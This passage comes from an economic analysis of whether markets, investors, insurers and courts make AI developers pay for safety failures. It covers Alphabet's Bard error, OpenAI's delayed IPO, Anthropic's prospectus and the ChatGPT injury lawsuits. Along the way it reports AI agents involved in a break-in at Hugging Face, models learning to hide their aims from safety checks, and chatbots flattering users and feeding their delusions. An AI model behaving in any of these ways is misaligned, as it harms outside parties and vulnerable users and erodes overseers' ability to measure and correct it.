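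These experiments probably exaggerate what happens in a market. Someone who reads about "a chatbot" that misbehaves has no company to blame and no competitor to turn to. ChatGPT's users had both, and its competitors gained during the boycott. US downloads of Gemini, which had no part in the dispute, rose by 9% as the news broke, compared with an average daily rise of 2% over the previous month. Americans' total daily use of chatbots was also 3.8% higher in April than in February.

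The boycott gave Anthropic an unusually good opportunity to win customers, because it had just publicly refused the kind of deal that OpenAI signed. There was no similar contrast between the two companies after the Hugging Face break-in. Both gained business customers more slowly in August than in July. Spillover from the break-in could explain this, but so could the August holidays and a slowdown in overall AI adoption that had already begun.

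Spillover may do more damage through voters than through customers. Before Anthropic filed to sell shares, CNBC reported that its prospectus would name public hostility to AI as a key risk, according to Gizmodo's *Anthropic Is Reportedly Being Upfront With Would-Be Investors About AI Backlash*. Anthropic thus expected the industry's reputation to hurt it, even though its own was excellent. Most of the cost of this kind of spillover falls on others, not on the lab that failed. If one lab's failure leads to a rule that costs each of five labs $100 million, that lab pays only a fifth of the total.

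### Safety as a brand

Anthropic has built its brand on safety, and 59% of the 592 people in Zou's survey who ranked both Claude and ChatGPT for trustworthiness put Claude higher. Among Claude's users, 76% placed it in their top three, compared with only 41% of people who knew of it but didn't use it. Zou concludes that trust in Claude comes from using it, but it is equally possible that people who trust Claude are more likely to start using it. About 78% of ChatGPT's users also put their own assistant in their top three.

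*Pathways to AGI* (2026) suggests that Anthropic's mission and commercial interests may fit together better than critics had assumed, based on the surge of users after the company's refusal. That is plausible for a public refusal, but not for precautions that customers can't see.

Such a brand may also make a failure more expensive, because customers can see it as a broken promise. Harrison Rolfes, a PitchBook analyst, said in Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* that an agent's failure could damage business customers' trust. He said investors should expect Anthropic to disclose more about this risk than almost any other AI company, since safety is central to its brand.

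So far, customers have not left Anthropic for weakening a promise. In February 2026 it loosened its pledge to halt development, and the share of businesses on Ramp that were its customers then grew faster than ever. But few buyers read a safety framework, and loosening one does not itself hurt anyone. A serious accident involving Claude would test customers' loyalty much more.

Suppose that a reputation for safety brings a developer 5% more revenue each year, but that a serious failure then costs it 20% of a year's revenue instead of 10%. The reputation is worth having unless the chance of such a failure is above 50% a year. It also strengthens the case for caution. At Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026, the additional 10% would be $6.8 billion, so lowering the probability of a failure by one percentage point would be worth another $68 million, about a quarter of the $283 million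 that a month's delay was assumed to cost. The larger loss would also give Anthropic a stronger reason to hide a failure.

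## Do investors and insurers charge for safety failures?

Investors can react to a failure long before customers do. A share price depends on what people expect a company to earn over many years, so it can fall on the day of the news even if every customer stays. The sums are also much larger. Alphabet was worth nearly $1.4 trillion in early February 2023, so a 1% fall in its share price would have cost its shareholders about $14 billion. But share prices move every day for many reasons, so it is hard to work out how much of a fall the failure caused.

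### How an event study works

Economists usually answer that question with an event study, a method that estimates what a piece of news did to a company's share price. They first measure how the share normally moves with the market, often over several months before the news. A regression, which fits a line through those daily returns, gives two numbers, α and β:

*expected return = α + β × market return*

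Here α is the share's typical return on a day when the market doesn't move, which is usually close to zero, and β is the share's sensitivity to the market. A share with a β of 1.1 typically rises by 1.1% when the market rises by 1%.

The economist then puts the market's return on the day of the news into the formula and subtracts the result from the share's actual return to get the abnormal return. To allow for leaks and slow reactions, the economist adds up the abnormal returns for a few days around the news, which gives the cumulative abnormal return. Finally, the economist compares this total with the share's ordinary unexplained movements, because an abnormal return of −1% means little for a share that often moves that much for no visible reason.

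Many event studies also include an industry index in the regression. *How 'Spillover' Effects Can Skew AI Securities Class Actions* (Johannesson, Wurgaft and Nguyen, 2026) explains how this can distort the results. When Intel announced a delay to its next generation of chips in July 2020, shares in its rival AMD rose, so an index that included AMD would have made Intel's expected return too high and its loss look too large. When regulators approved Biogen's Alzheimer's drug in June 2021, shares in Eli Lilly, which was developing a similar drug, also rose, so an index that included Eli Lilly would have hidden part of Biogen's gain.

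The problem is worse for AI because news about it affects so many companies. After Anthropic released a legal tool in February 2026, shares fell in Thomson Reuters, RELX and Wolters Kluwer, which sell information and software to lawyers. Johannesson and colleagues suggest leaving affected companies out of the index, or checking the result against the wider market alone.

### Alphabet and Bard's mistake

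Alphabet's fall in February 2023 is the best-known share price reaction to an AI error. An advertisement for Bard, Google's new chatbot, included an answer that wrongly credited the James Webb Space Telescope with the first picture of a planet outside the solar system. A telescope in Chile took the first one in 2004. Reuters reported the mistake on 8 February, and Alphabet's shares closed 7.7% lower that day.

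The table works out the abnormal returns, assuming that Alphabet's α was zero and its β was 1.1.

| Day in February 2023 | Alphabet's return | S&P 500's return | Expected return | Abnormal return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 February | +4.6% | +1.3% | +1.4% | +3.2% |
| 8 February | −7.7% | −1.1% | −1.2% | −6.5% |
| 9 February | −4.4% | −0.9% | −1.0% | −3.4% |

Alphabet's shares fell about 7.7% on the day of the report, and the wider market's movement explains only 1.2 points of that. The other 6.5 points were worth about $90 billion. If Alphabet's shares usually moved around 1.5% a day for reasons unrelated to the market, a 6.5% fall was very unlikely to be chance.

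The total depends heavily on which days the study includes. Alphabet's cumulative abnormal return was −9.9% over 8 and 9 February, but −6.7% with 7 February included. There is a case for including that day because Google had announced Bard the evening before, and investors may later have been taking back a gain that Bard had produced. Alphabet also made up about 3% of the S&P 500, so its fall accounted for roughly a fifth of the index's fall on 8 February. Excluding Alphabet from the index would raise its abnormal loss that day slightly, to about 6.7%.

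An event study can't show which news investors were reacting to. Google held an event in Paris on the same day, and many viewers thought it lacked substance. Microsoft had presented its new Bing chatbot the day before, so investors were already comparing the two companies.

If Google's error had made investors afraid of unreliable AI in general, Microsoft's shares should also have fallen more than the market. On 8 February they fell by only 0.3%, less than the market did, which looks more like how AMD's shares reacted to Intel's delay. Microsoft's shares hardly moved a few days later, when the press reported that its own demonstration of Bing had contained several errors. By mid-May, after Google had presented a range of new AI products, Alphabet's shares were above their level before the error, even though the market had slipped slightly.

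Investors therefore seem to have feared that Google was losing the race, and took the error as a sign of it. That fear gives a developer a reason to hurry, whereas a fear that its product is unsafe would give it a reason to wait. Google opened Bard to the public in the United States and Britain six weeks later. The $90 billion fall in its market value is a poor measure of how much investors penalize a lack of safety.

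### What studies of many failures find

A single case can mislead, so researchers average the abnormal returns over many cases. Song, Deng and Wang (2024), in *Are companies better off with AI?*, studied 120 failures of AI services at listed companies. They found that the failures reduced the companies' value, especially for small companies and in more recent events. Accuracy failures reduced value the most, followed by safety and privacy failures, and then fairness failures.

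That is roughly the order one would expect if investors care more about customers than about bystanders. An inaccurate product is worse for the person who pays for it, while an unfair one may work well for its buyer, such as a bank or an employer, and harm the people it rejects. The same difference helped explain why developers fixed other chatbots faster than xAI fixed Grok.

The same loss is a smaller percentage of a larger company's value. A failure that costs $500 million takes 5% off a company worth $10 billion but only 0.03% off one worth $1.5 trillion. Results from ordinary listed companies, many of which buy AI from others, may therefore overstate the percentage that a frontier developer would lose.

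*How artificial intelligence incidents affect banks and financial services firms?* (Durongkadej, Hu and Wang, 2024) reports a far larger effect, an average cumulative abnormal return of −21.04% across five American banks and financial companies. That figure is hard to believe. Even the widely publicized Bard error took less than half as much off Alphabet. A single very large loss can't easily explain the average either. If each company counted equally and four of them lost 2%, the fifth would have to lose 97%. The figure probably includes the effect of other bad news from around the same time.

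Durongkadej and colleagues also found that companies with AI incidents had weaker cash flows and a higher risk of bankruptcy than companies without them. Incidents may damage banks, or struggling banks may have more incidents. Their estimate of the spillover to the rest of the financial industry is smaller, at −0.13% over three days. That would be a loss of $6.5 billion for an industry worth $5 trillion, but such a small movement is very hard to distinguish from noise.

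Research on cyber incidents is a useful check because it has more data and a longer history. *Reassessing the market impact of cyber incidents* (Maréchal, Celeny and colleagues) used news reports from 2012 to 2022 to study 119 listed companies. It measured returns over a three-day window, as described in an earlier version, *Prioritizing Investments in Cybersecurity* (Celeny, Maréchal and colleagues, 2024). The average abnormal return was −0.89%, and the lost value over the whole period totalled $277 billion. By the usual calculation, such a result would occur by chance much less than 1% of the time, but after two corrections it was no longer statistically significant.

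One correction allows for the fact that shares swing more than usual around important news, so calm months understate the uncertainty. The other allows for companies whose shares move together. If *N* events each have a standard deviation of σ, and the average correlation between them is ρ, the standard error of the average is

*(σ / √N) × √(1 + (N − 1)ρ)*

Suppose there are 100 events, σ is 4% and ρ is only 0.05. Without the correlation, the standard error is 0.4%, and an average loss of 0.89% is 2.2 standard errors from zero, which most researchers would call significant. With the correlation, the standard error is about 0.98%, and the same loss is only 0.9 standard errors from zero. The standard error more than doubles because similar companies provide far less independent evidence than unrelated ones.

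The correction does not change the estimate of −0.89%. In this invented example, the data would fit anything from a loss of nearly 3% to a gain of 1%. Maréchal and colleagues' study is therefore weak evidence that investors ignore cyber incidents, but a good reason to distrust older studies that found a clear penalty. The same problem could affect any study of AI failures, since technology shares tend to rise and fall together.

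Some kinds of cyber incident did seem to lower companies' market value. Data breaches cost companies an average of 1.3%, or $1.9 billion, and incidents at health companies cost 5.2%, or $1.2 billion. Ransomware attacks, in which criminals lock a company's data and demand money, had no clear effect. These results call for some caution, because researchers who test many groups will find a few significant differences by chance. But they make sense, because a data breach mostly hurts customers and patients, and privacy law can make the company pay for that harm. Investors may therefore mark down a company for harming outsiders when they expect a court or regulator to make it pay.

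Maréchal and colleagues also cite an earlier study by Romanosky of more than 12,000 cyber incidents, which cost $6 million on average but $170,000 in the median case. A few disasters accounted for most of the total cost. If AI incidents have a similar pattern, we will learn little about the rare failures that could ruin a company by studying typical ones.

Still, the percentages give a rough idea of whether investors could make waiting worthwhile. Under the earlier assumptions, a month's delay at Anthropic pays for itself if an incident would cost the company $28 billion, or $14 billion if losing customers also saves computing. At a company value of $1.5 trillion, a fall of 0.89% would be about $13 billion, and a fall of 1.3% nearly $20 billion. Only the larger fall would reach the lower threshold, and neither would reach the higher one. If giant companies lose a smaller percentage than others,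 as Song and colleagues found, an ordinary incident would not reach either threshold.

### OpenAI's postponed share sale

OpenAI has no daily share price. Outsiders learn what investors think it is worth only when it raises money, which happens every few months. Each new valuation reflects all the news since the last one, so the effect of a single safety failure is hard to isolate. The share prices of listed shareholders such as Microsoft and SoftBank don't help much. If a company gets a tenth of its value from its stake in OpenAI, a 5% fall in OpenAI's value should lower its own by 0.5%, which would be too small to distinguish from its ordinary daily movements.

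The clearest financial effect of the summer's safety worries seemed to come on 12 September 2026, when Fortune released an interview in which Sam Altman ruled out an OpenAI IPO in 2026. He said that, given what was happening with safety, "right now would be an ill-advised moment to go public". Estrada (2026), in *OpenAI’s IPO wait grows longer as AI safety fears mount*, notes that OpenAI had filed confidentially in June for a possible IPO but had never published a target date.

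Investors were not put off. On 15 September the Financial Times reported early talks about a private investment that would value OpenAI at about $1.2 trillion, according to *OpenAI eyes a private round at a $1.5tn valuation* (Dina, 2026). Investors had started the talks. The New York Times added the next day that OpenAI thought it was worth at least $1.5 trillion because of demand for its coding tool and its latest models. The Information's *OpenAI's Next Round* also reported talks at a valuation of $1.2 trillion or more.

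The September offer was 41% above OpenAI's March valuation of $852 billion, although the break-in at Hugging Face had become public less than two months earlier. Some reports give a lower March figure because they leave out the money OpenAI raised that month. Dina gives $730 billion, which was the valuation before investors put in $122 billion.

The increase doesn't prove that the break-in cost OpenAI's owners nothing, because rapid growth can hide a loss of value just as it can hide a loss of users. If the break-in lowered the offer by 5%, investors would otherwise have proposed about $1.26 trillion, and the owners lost $63 billion without anybody noticing.

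OpenAI raised much less money than it wanted. Reuters reported on 7 November that the company had completed the first part of a funding round, having originally sought up to $30 billion at a valuation of $1.5 trillion (*OpenAI gets $11 billion funding at $1.25 trillion valuation, source says*, 2026). It had raised $15 billion by 12 November, according to a CNBC report cited in *OpenAI Raises $15 Billion at a $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (24/7 Wall St., 2026). By 2 December it had extended the round, with a target that was now $20 billion, according to a Financial Times report cited in *OpenAI Struggles to Close Its $20 Billion Round* (Pritchard, 2026).

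Safety was probably a real reason for the postponement, but there are at least three others. One is that a sale in 2027 would let the company show investors a better year. Deutscher (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*, reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, admitted in November that the first half of 2026 had been slow and said that growth picked up after the release of GPT-5.6 Sol in June.

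Anthropic was also about to sell shares, and Washington Examiner's *AI giant Anthropic files to go public* cites analysts who thought there might not be enough investor demand for two huge AI share sales at once. A person familiar with the talks also told Bloomberg that a private funding round could let OpenAI delay its listing by one or two quarters.

OpenAI's spending plans could support either side of the argument. The company had committed more than $665 billion to chips and data centres, according to a July report by The Information that Deutscher cites. With commitments that large, it would eventually need public investors, so postponing the listing was a real sacrifice. But a prospectus would also have exposed those commitments to much closer scrutiny.

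Altman's explanation deserves some weight because he gave it on the record and OpenAI was dealing with a serious incident at the time. *OpenAI delaying IPO amid AI safety concerns, Sam Altman says* (Berkowitz and Phifer, 2026) quotes him as saying that he was happy to do the safety work "as a private company". But safety is also the most flattering reason he could have given, and Anthropic went ahead with its own sale amid the same public alarm. The two companies may have acted differently because of the break-in. OpenAI would have had to describe it in a prospectus, along with the inquiries that followed, while still finding out what its agents had done. If so, the safety explanation is hard to separate from the commercial ones.

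### What Anthropic told its investors

Anthropic published its prospectus on 26 October 2026. A prospectus, or S-1, is the document a company files with the US securities regulator before selling shares to the public. It includes a list of risk factors, which took up about 94 of the roughly 300 pages in Anthropic's prospectus, according to *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026).

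Anthropic warned that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and said that some of its own staff shared this concern. Its models do a growing share of its coding and research, including safety research, so if they behaved badly they could weaken the work meant to control them. The company also said its models had become better at evading some safety techniques, for example by hiding their aims, so it might become less able to measure their alignment.

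Anthropic also called its existing safeguards "incomplete" and acknowledged that people had already got past some of them, as ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) reports. Its most capable models had shown abilities that could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. Associated Press' *Risks Spelled Out for Anthropic Investors Include Possible Harms From Runaway AI* (2026) reports the company's warning that models could develop too quickly for it to put adequate safety measures in place. This is close to an admission that Anthropic might one day move faster than it thinks safe.

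Risk factors are weak evidence of what a company really fears. A company that warns investors about a danger is harder to sue if the harm occurs, so its lawyers have a reason to include more warnings. The warnings may even reassure investors. Maréchal and colleagues cite a study by Gordon, Loeb and Sohail, who compared 1,641 companies that chose to disclose information about their computer security with more than 19,000 that didn't. Those that disclosed were worth more, but disclosure may not have raised their value, because well-run companies may be more willing to talk about security.

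Investors could read that Anthropic's product might end humanity, but this evidently did not deter them from buying its shares. In November, Anthropic (2026) offered 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each. It sold them at $83, above that range, which valued the company at $1.5 trillion, according to *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share* (Associated Press, 2026).

Many investors probably didn't believe the warning, or thought it very unlikely to come true. But even an investor who did believe it would have little reason to pay less for the shares. Suppose there is a 10% chance that AI destroys civilisation. If it did, Anthropic's shares would be worthless, but so would shares in a supermarket, government bonds and the investor's house. Choosing another investment gives no protection, so the danger hardly affects the relative prices of shares.

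Investors can avoid losses from a smaller catastrophe by owning other assets, so they should charge for that risk, but only up to the value of their shares, which is the most they can lose. If a company worth $1.5 trillion caused a disaster that did $10 trillion of damage, its shareholders would bear at most $1.5 trillion of it. The rest would be an external cost that the share price can't reflect.

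### The autumn sell-off

AI shares fell sharply in October and November 2026, but this was not a delayed reaction to the summer's incidents. The table shows how investors valued the two companies over the year.

| Time in 2026 | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| March | $852 billion | |
| May | | $965 billion |
| September | $1.2 trillion offered, $1.5 trillion sought | |
| October | | About $2 trillion expected |
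| November | $1.25 trillion | $1.5 trillion |

The timing of the falls in technology shares doesn't fit a safety scare. The public learned on 21 July of OpenAI's role in the break-in, but the Nasdaq Composite, an index with many technology companies, reached a record in October. The worst day was 5 November, when the index fell 5.5%. Reuters attributed the fall to worries about financing, the returns on AI spending and whether the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections would slow the building of data centres. According to SiliconANGLE, where Deutscher writes, an earlier fall, in October, followed a report that OpenAI's revenue was much lower than investors had believed.

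The worry about the elections has some connection with public hostility to AI, which incidents may have contributed to. But local anger over electricity bills is a more direct reason to oppose a data centre than a break-in at a software company is.

Anthropic also fell further short of expectations than OpenAI. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic sets IPO range valuing it at up to $1.4 trillion*, pointed out that the $2 trillion valuation some had talked about was well above the top of the company's price range. Even the final price valued Anthropic 25% below that figure, while OpenAI's value was 17% below what it had sought. If the break-in had caused the fall, OpenAI's shortfall should have been larger. But nobody had paid either starting price, so the comparison is only suggestive.

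Investors paid slightly more for each dollar of revenue at OpenAI, which had the break-in, than at Anthropic. OpenAI finished the third quarter with annualised revenue of $50 billion, according to Deutscher, so its value was about 25 times its revenue. Anthropic's revenue in that quarter was $17 billion, or $68 billion annualised, which gives a ratio of about 22. The two revenue figures may not follow the same definition, and OpenAI was still having trouble finding enough buyers at its price, but there is no sign of a large penalty for the break-in.

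Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November. They fell by more than 10% on the second day as the wider sell-off spread (Dina, 2026, *Anthropic shares fall over 10% as its total raise hits $119.5bn*). The warnings in the prospectus can't explain that drop, because they had been public for almost four weeks.

Once Anthropic's shares traded publicly, outsiders could see how investors reacted to individual safety decisions. Critics expected the listing to test the company's commitment to put safety ahead of profit, according to *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (McQue, 2026). *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that on 30 November the company said it had paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up. Its shares jumped, according to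 *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026).

This is the best evidence so far that investors don't always punish caution. They may have thought that a pause made an expensive disaster less likely. They may also have concluded that Anthropic was far enough ahead to pause without losing its lead, or that its unreleased models were extremely powerful, and in either case they would not have been rewarding safety for its own sake. An event study could hardly settle the matter, because Anthropic's shares had traded on only six earlier days, far too few to estimate how they normally move with the market.

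### What insurers will cover

Insurers could put a price on safety more directly than shareholders do. An insurer that covers a developer's failures has a reason to inspect the developer's safeguards and charge careless companies more. If a developer has a 2% chance each year of facing $10 billion in claims, a fair annual premium would be $200 million, before the insurer's costs and profit. If better testing halves that risk and the insurer can verify the reduction, the developer saves $100 million a year, whether or not an incident occurs.

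However, many insurers have been trying to avoid covering harm from AI. Verisk drafts policy forms for much of the American industry, and since January 2026 its standard wording has let insurers exclude harm caused by generative AI from a business's general liability cover. The insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a much broader exclusion, for policies that protect directors and professionals, that applies to almost any use or development of AI. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that Berkley, AIG and Great American had asked American regulators for permission to use such exclusions, though AIG said it had no plans at the time to apply them.

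Other insurers sell policies designed for AI. Munich Re, a German company that insures businesses and other insurers, has covered poor performance by AI systems since 2018. In 2025 the start-up Armilla began offering cover through Lloyd's of London that pays legal claims when a chatbot or other tool performs worse than it did when the insurer assessed it. Another start-up, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, audits AI agents against its own safety standard and insures those that pass. These policies mostly suit companies that use AI, because an insurer can assess one tool doing one job much more easily than a general model with a billion users.

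The main difficulty for insurers is that one fault can harm many customers at once. Suppose an insurer has 10,000 customers, each with a 1% chance of losing $1 million in a year. If the losses are independent, the insurer should expect about 100 claims and will almost never see more than 130, so a reserve of $130 million is enough. Now suppose all the customers use the same model, and each year there is a 1% chance of a fault that hits every one of them. The average loss is still $100 million a year, but in a year when the fault occurs, the insurer has to pay $10 billion.

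Anthropic warned in its prospectus that a catastrophic AI incident might be too large for any single insurer, or even the whole insurance industry, to cover. The warning is plausible, since the industry already has a similar problem with cyber attacks. Maréchal and colleagues cite an estimate by Bouveret that possible losses from cyber attacks in the financial sector were several orders of magnitude larger than the cyber insurance market could cover.

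Developers have had some insurance, but not much for companies of their size. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had cover of up to $300 million for new AI risks, though another source told the newspaper the figure was much lower. A year later, $300 million was a little over two days of OpenAI's revenue. The newspaper also reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were considering using investors' money to settle large claims.

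Insurers also lack the information to set a fair price. They can estimate the risk of a car accident from millions of past ones, but nearly half of reported AI incidents have no known developer, and models change every few months. An insurer that can't tell a careful developer from a careless one has to charge both the same premium. Insurance might then make developers less careful, because the insurer would pay for the failure and better testing wouldn't lower the premium.

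An insurance exclusion gives a developer more reason to prevent failures, because it has to pay for them itself, at least until its money runs out. But the victims of a large failure may be worse off, because a bankrupt developer can't compensate them in full. Exclusions also move some of the risk to businesses that use AI, whose ordinary policies may no longer cover a chatbot's mistakes. Those businesses could demand that the developer promise to cover their losses, or choose a model that an insurer will cover. Either would give even an uninsured developer a commercial reason to be careful.

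## What can courts make a developer pay?

Once a developer's insurance runs out, it pays for its own failures only if somebody can force it to. Victims can ask a court for compensation, and states can ask for penalties and changes to the product. Such cases have multiplied since 2024, most of them against OpenAI over conversations with ChatGPT. None had led to a reported verdict by early December 2026, so nobody knows what a jury would award.

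### What a claimant has to prove

American claimants rely mainly on three kinds of law, whose details vary from state to state.

| | Negligence | Product liability | Consumer protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the claimant must prove | The developer took less care than a reasonable company would, and this caused the injury | The product had a defective design or lacked a necessary warning, and this caused the injury | The company misled people about the product or sold it by unfair methods |
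| Must the company have been careless? | Yes | Usually not | Usually not |
| Who usually sues | Victims and their families | Victims and their families | State attorneys general |
| What a court can order | Compensation, sometimes punitive damages | Compensation, sometimes punitive damages | A penalty for each violation, changes to the product |

In October 2026 the parents of a woman with epilepsy sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT designed a schedule for reducing the medication that kept her alive, according to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*. To win on negligence, they would need to show that a reasonable developer would have stopped ChatGPT from doing this. To win on product liability in California, they could show either that ChatGPT was less safe than an ordinary user expects or that the dangers of its design outweighed the benefits. A state suing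 under consumer protection law would have to show that OpenAI had misled people about how reliable ChatGPT was, but it usually wouldn't have to prove that the advice caused the death.

The parents also say that ChatGPT was in effect practising medicine without a licence. Under a rule called negligence per se, breaking a safety law can count as carelessness in itself, so the claimant doesn't have to argue about what a reasonable developer would do. Four of eight early ChatGPT suits in California rely on this rule, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026).

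### Section 230 and free speech

Section 230, part of a 1996 law, bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher of what somebody else wrote. It has protected social networks for decades but is a poor fit for chatbots, which compose their own answers. A developer could argue that its model only follows the user's prompt, much as xAI has argued in London. But the protection doesn't extend to anyone who helped create the content, even in part.

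The Next Web (2026) reports that courts have already rejected this defence for chatbots, but the best-known ruling doesn't establish that, because the defendants relied mainly on free speech. In that case, Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, a company whose users talk to invented characters, along with its founders and Google. Her son, Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, had died by suicide in February 2024. According to Futurism, the defendants argued that a chatbot's output is speech and that the First Amendment protects even speech that allegedly leads to suicide.

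In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let almost all of Garcia's claims proceed, according to Center for Humane Technology's *Legal Milestone in AI Accountability*, a statement that applauded the ruling. Conway was not prepared to decide at that stage that the chatbot's output was speech. She also treated the app as a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about the ideas it expressed. A claimant can therefore challenge a lack of age checks more easily than a particular sentence in the chatbot's output. But many claims concern both design and words, such as a complaint that ChatGPT flatters suicidal users.

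The ruling doesn't bind other courts, and a judge at that stage assumes the claimant's facts are true. Character.AI and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle with Garcia and several other families. Stan (2026), in *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment*, counts the settlement among the signs that AI companies have fewer legal protections than they think. That may be right, but the settlement means no appeal court will review Conway's ruling, and because its terms are confidential, the public doesn't know what the families received.

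OpenAI has won at least one case outright. ChatGPT invented an accusation that Mark Walters, a radio host, had embezzled money, and he sued for defamation. A Georgia judge ruled for OpenAI in May 2025, partly because the company had warned users that ChatGPT makes mistakes and the journalist who saw the accusation hadn't believed it. Such a warning would help OpenAI much less against a claim that ChatGPT deepened a teenager's despair.

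### *Raine v. OpenAI* and the problem of cause

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued that August. Their *First Amended Complaint* brings strict product liability and negligence claims over both ChatGPT's design and OpenAI's failure to warn of its dangers.

OpenAI replied in November that Adam's misuse of ChatGPT had caused his actions (Kang, 2025, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Can't Be Blamed For Teen's Suicide*). The company also said that ChatGPT had urged him more than 100 times to seek help. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, objected that OpenAI was blaming Adam for using ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act", Metz reported for Bloomberg.

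The hundred warnings could help either side. They show that OpenAI had built a safeguard, but also that ChatGPT repeatedly detected a danger and continued the conversation. Misuse is a weaker defence if the company could have foreseen it. In October 2025, OpenAI disclosed a share of suicidal users that amounts to around 1.2 million people a week.

OpenAI may do better with the argument that some users would have died anyway. Suppose 300 users die, and 200 of them would have died even if chatbots did not exist, so the developer caused 100 deaths. A civil court usually asks whether the defendant more likely than not caused the harm, and the probability is only a third for each death. If the families have only these statistics, they all lose and the developer pays nothing. If the developer had caused 160 of the 300 deaths, every family could win, and it would pay for 140 deaths it did not cause.

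Chat records make individual cases easier to prove than these statistics suggest. Few makers of a dangerous product have a word-for-word record of how each customer used it. A jury can read what ChatGPT wrote in the hours before a death and judge whether it made a difference.

The Raines' suit had an effect long before any trial. Metz reports that after they sued, OpenAI announced changes including parental controls and alerts to parents when a teenager may be in distress.

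### Twelve cases in one court

On 3 February 2026, the San Francisco Superior Court joined the Raines' case with eleven others in proceeding 5431 (*Order Re: Petition for Coordination*, 2026). Five of the first eight cases concern deaths, and two of the dead were minors. The claimants allege that OpenAI fostered psychological dependency through ChatGPT's memory for intimate details, imitation of empathy, flattery and constant availability.

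OpenAI supported joining the cases and the Raines opposed it, probably because joining them would cause delay. The order paused every case until a judge took over the joint proceeding, and OpenAI had already asked for a pause. If a developer earns 10% a year on its money, paying $100 million three years later costs it about $75 million in today's terms. Joining the cases also helps claimants, who can share experts and documents. National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) describes the order as a step from isolated complaints to large-scale product litigation.

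One of the twelve cases could show whether a developer must pay for harm to someone other than the user. A bank is suing on behalf of the estate of Suzanne Adams, whose son, Stein-Erik Soelberg, killed her and then himself. The bank alleges that ChatGPT "eagerly accepted every seed" of his delusions, as Courthouse News reports. Product liability in California has covered bystanders since 1969, so the bank need not show that Adams was a customer. OpenAI can still argue that her son's act caused her death. In April a federal judge let a related suit over the two deaths continue, but decided only that it didn't have to wait for the state case, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026).

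Judges can also issue orders before anyone has proved a case. In the same month, a woman told a San Francisco court that ChatGPT had fuelled her ex-boyfriend's delusions about her. The judge ordered OpenAI to keep his account suspended for at least three weeks (Bloomberg Law, *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*, 2026). The order may have protected her, and it cost OpenAI almost nothing.

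In October, Tech Justice Law (2026), a group that represents many of the claimants, announced three more suits. One is over the death of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old who the group says had no history of mental health problems. If that is true, OpenAI will find it harder to argue that he was already in crisis.

Even if the claimants win, compensation for individuals may be small for a company of OpenAI's size. The Next Web reported that juries in New Mexico and Los Angeles ordered social media companies to pay a combined $381 million in March 2026. The New Mexico award was $375 million, so the Los Angeles award was about $6 million. If 50 ChatGPT claimants each won $6 million, OpenAI would owe $300 million, or about two days' revenue.

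### What the states allege

State lawsuits could cost a developer far more. Florida filed the first one against OpenAI on 1 June 2026. It makes consumer protection, product liability and other injury claims, according to State AG Report's *Florida AG Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*. The state's attorney general, James Uthmeier, alleges that OpenAI ignored warnings from inside and outside the company and put speed to market ahead of users' safety (Fortune, 2026). He also wants to hold Sam Altman personally liable. Stan writes that the penalties could reach billions of dollars.

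On 12 June, New York's attorney general served OpenAI with a subpoena on behalf of 42 states. It demands records on advertising, consumer and health data, how ChatGPT treats children and older people, and how it keeps users engaged, including through flattery. Harvey (2026), in *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing*, calls this the broadest state investigation yet into an AI company. A subpoena is only a demand for documents, and many investigations end without a suit. OpenAI said it took the states' concerns seriously and would "engage constructively" with them (*OpenAI Probed by Coalition of State Attorneys General*, Bloomberg Law, 2026).

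Eight states then sued separately on 14 October: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. They share lawyers, and their complaints contain long identical passages (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). The states mainly allege that OpenAI claimed its products were safe when they were harmful. They say it kept up this appearance of safety through its largely abandoned non-profit status, an unfulfilled pledge to devote more computing power to safety research, and age ratings of 12 or 13 and over for its app. They also accuse it of hurrying from one model to the next without enough testing.

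The states also cite OpenAI's admissions about the Hugging Face break-in, and Iowa makes a separate claim over the testing of autonomous agents. The break-in harmed Hugging Face, not ChatGPT's customers, and Hugging Face would receive nothing from these suits. But the states can use the break-in as evidence that OpenAI's assurances were false. Consumer protection law may therefore make a developer pay for a failure that harmed outsiders if it had advertised its caution.

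OpenAI denies that it neglects safety. It says it has built protections for teenagers that many rivals lack, including parental controls and break reminders. It also says that nearly nine in ten teenagers who use ChatGPT do so for learning, information, skills or productivity, and that teenagers spend under 15 minutes a day on it on average (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*). That average is a poor guide to the few who use it for hours, who are probably in the most danger. On rogue agents, OpenAI says its review of misaligned models has found nothing close to the July incident.

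Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) notes that all of the incidents in the complaints may date from before August, when OpenAI released a version of ChatGPT for teenagers. Common Sense Media, a group that reviews technology for families, said in October that some of that version's protections didn't work as intended. A later improvement doesn't excuse earlier deception, but it may persuade a judge that a court order is unnecessary.

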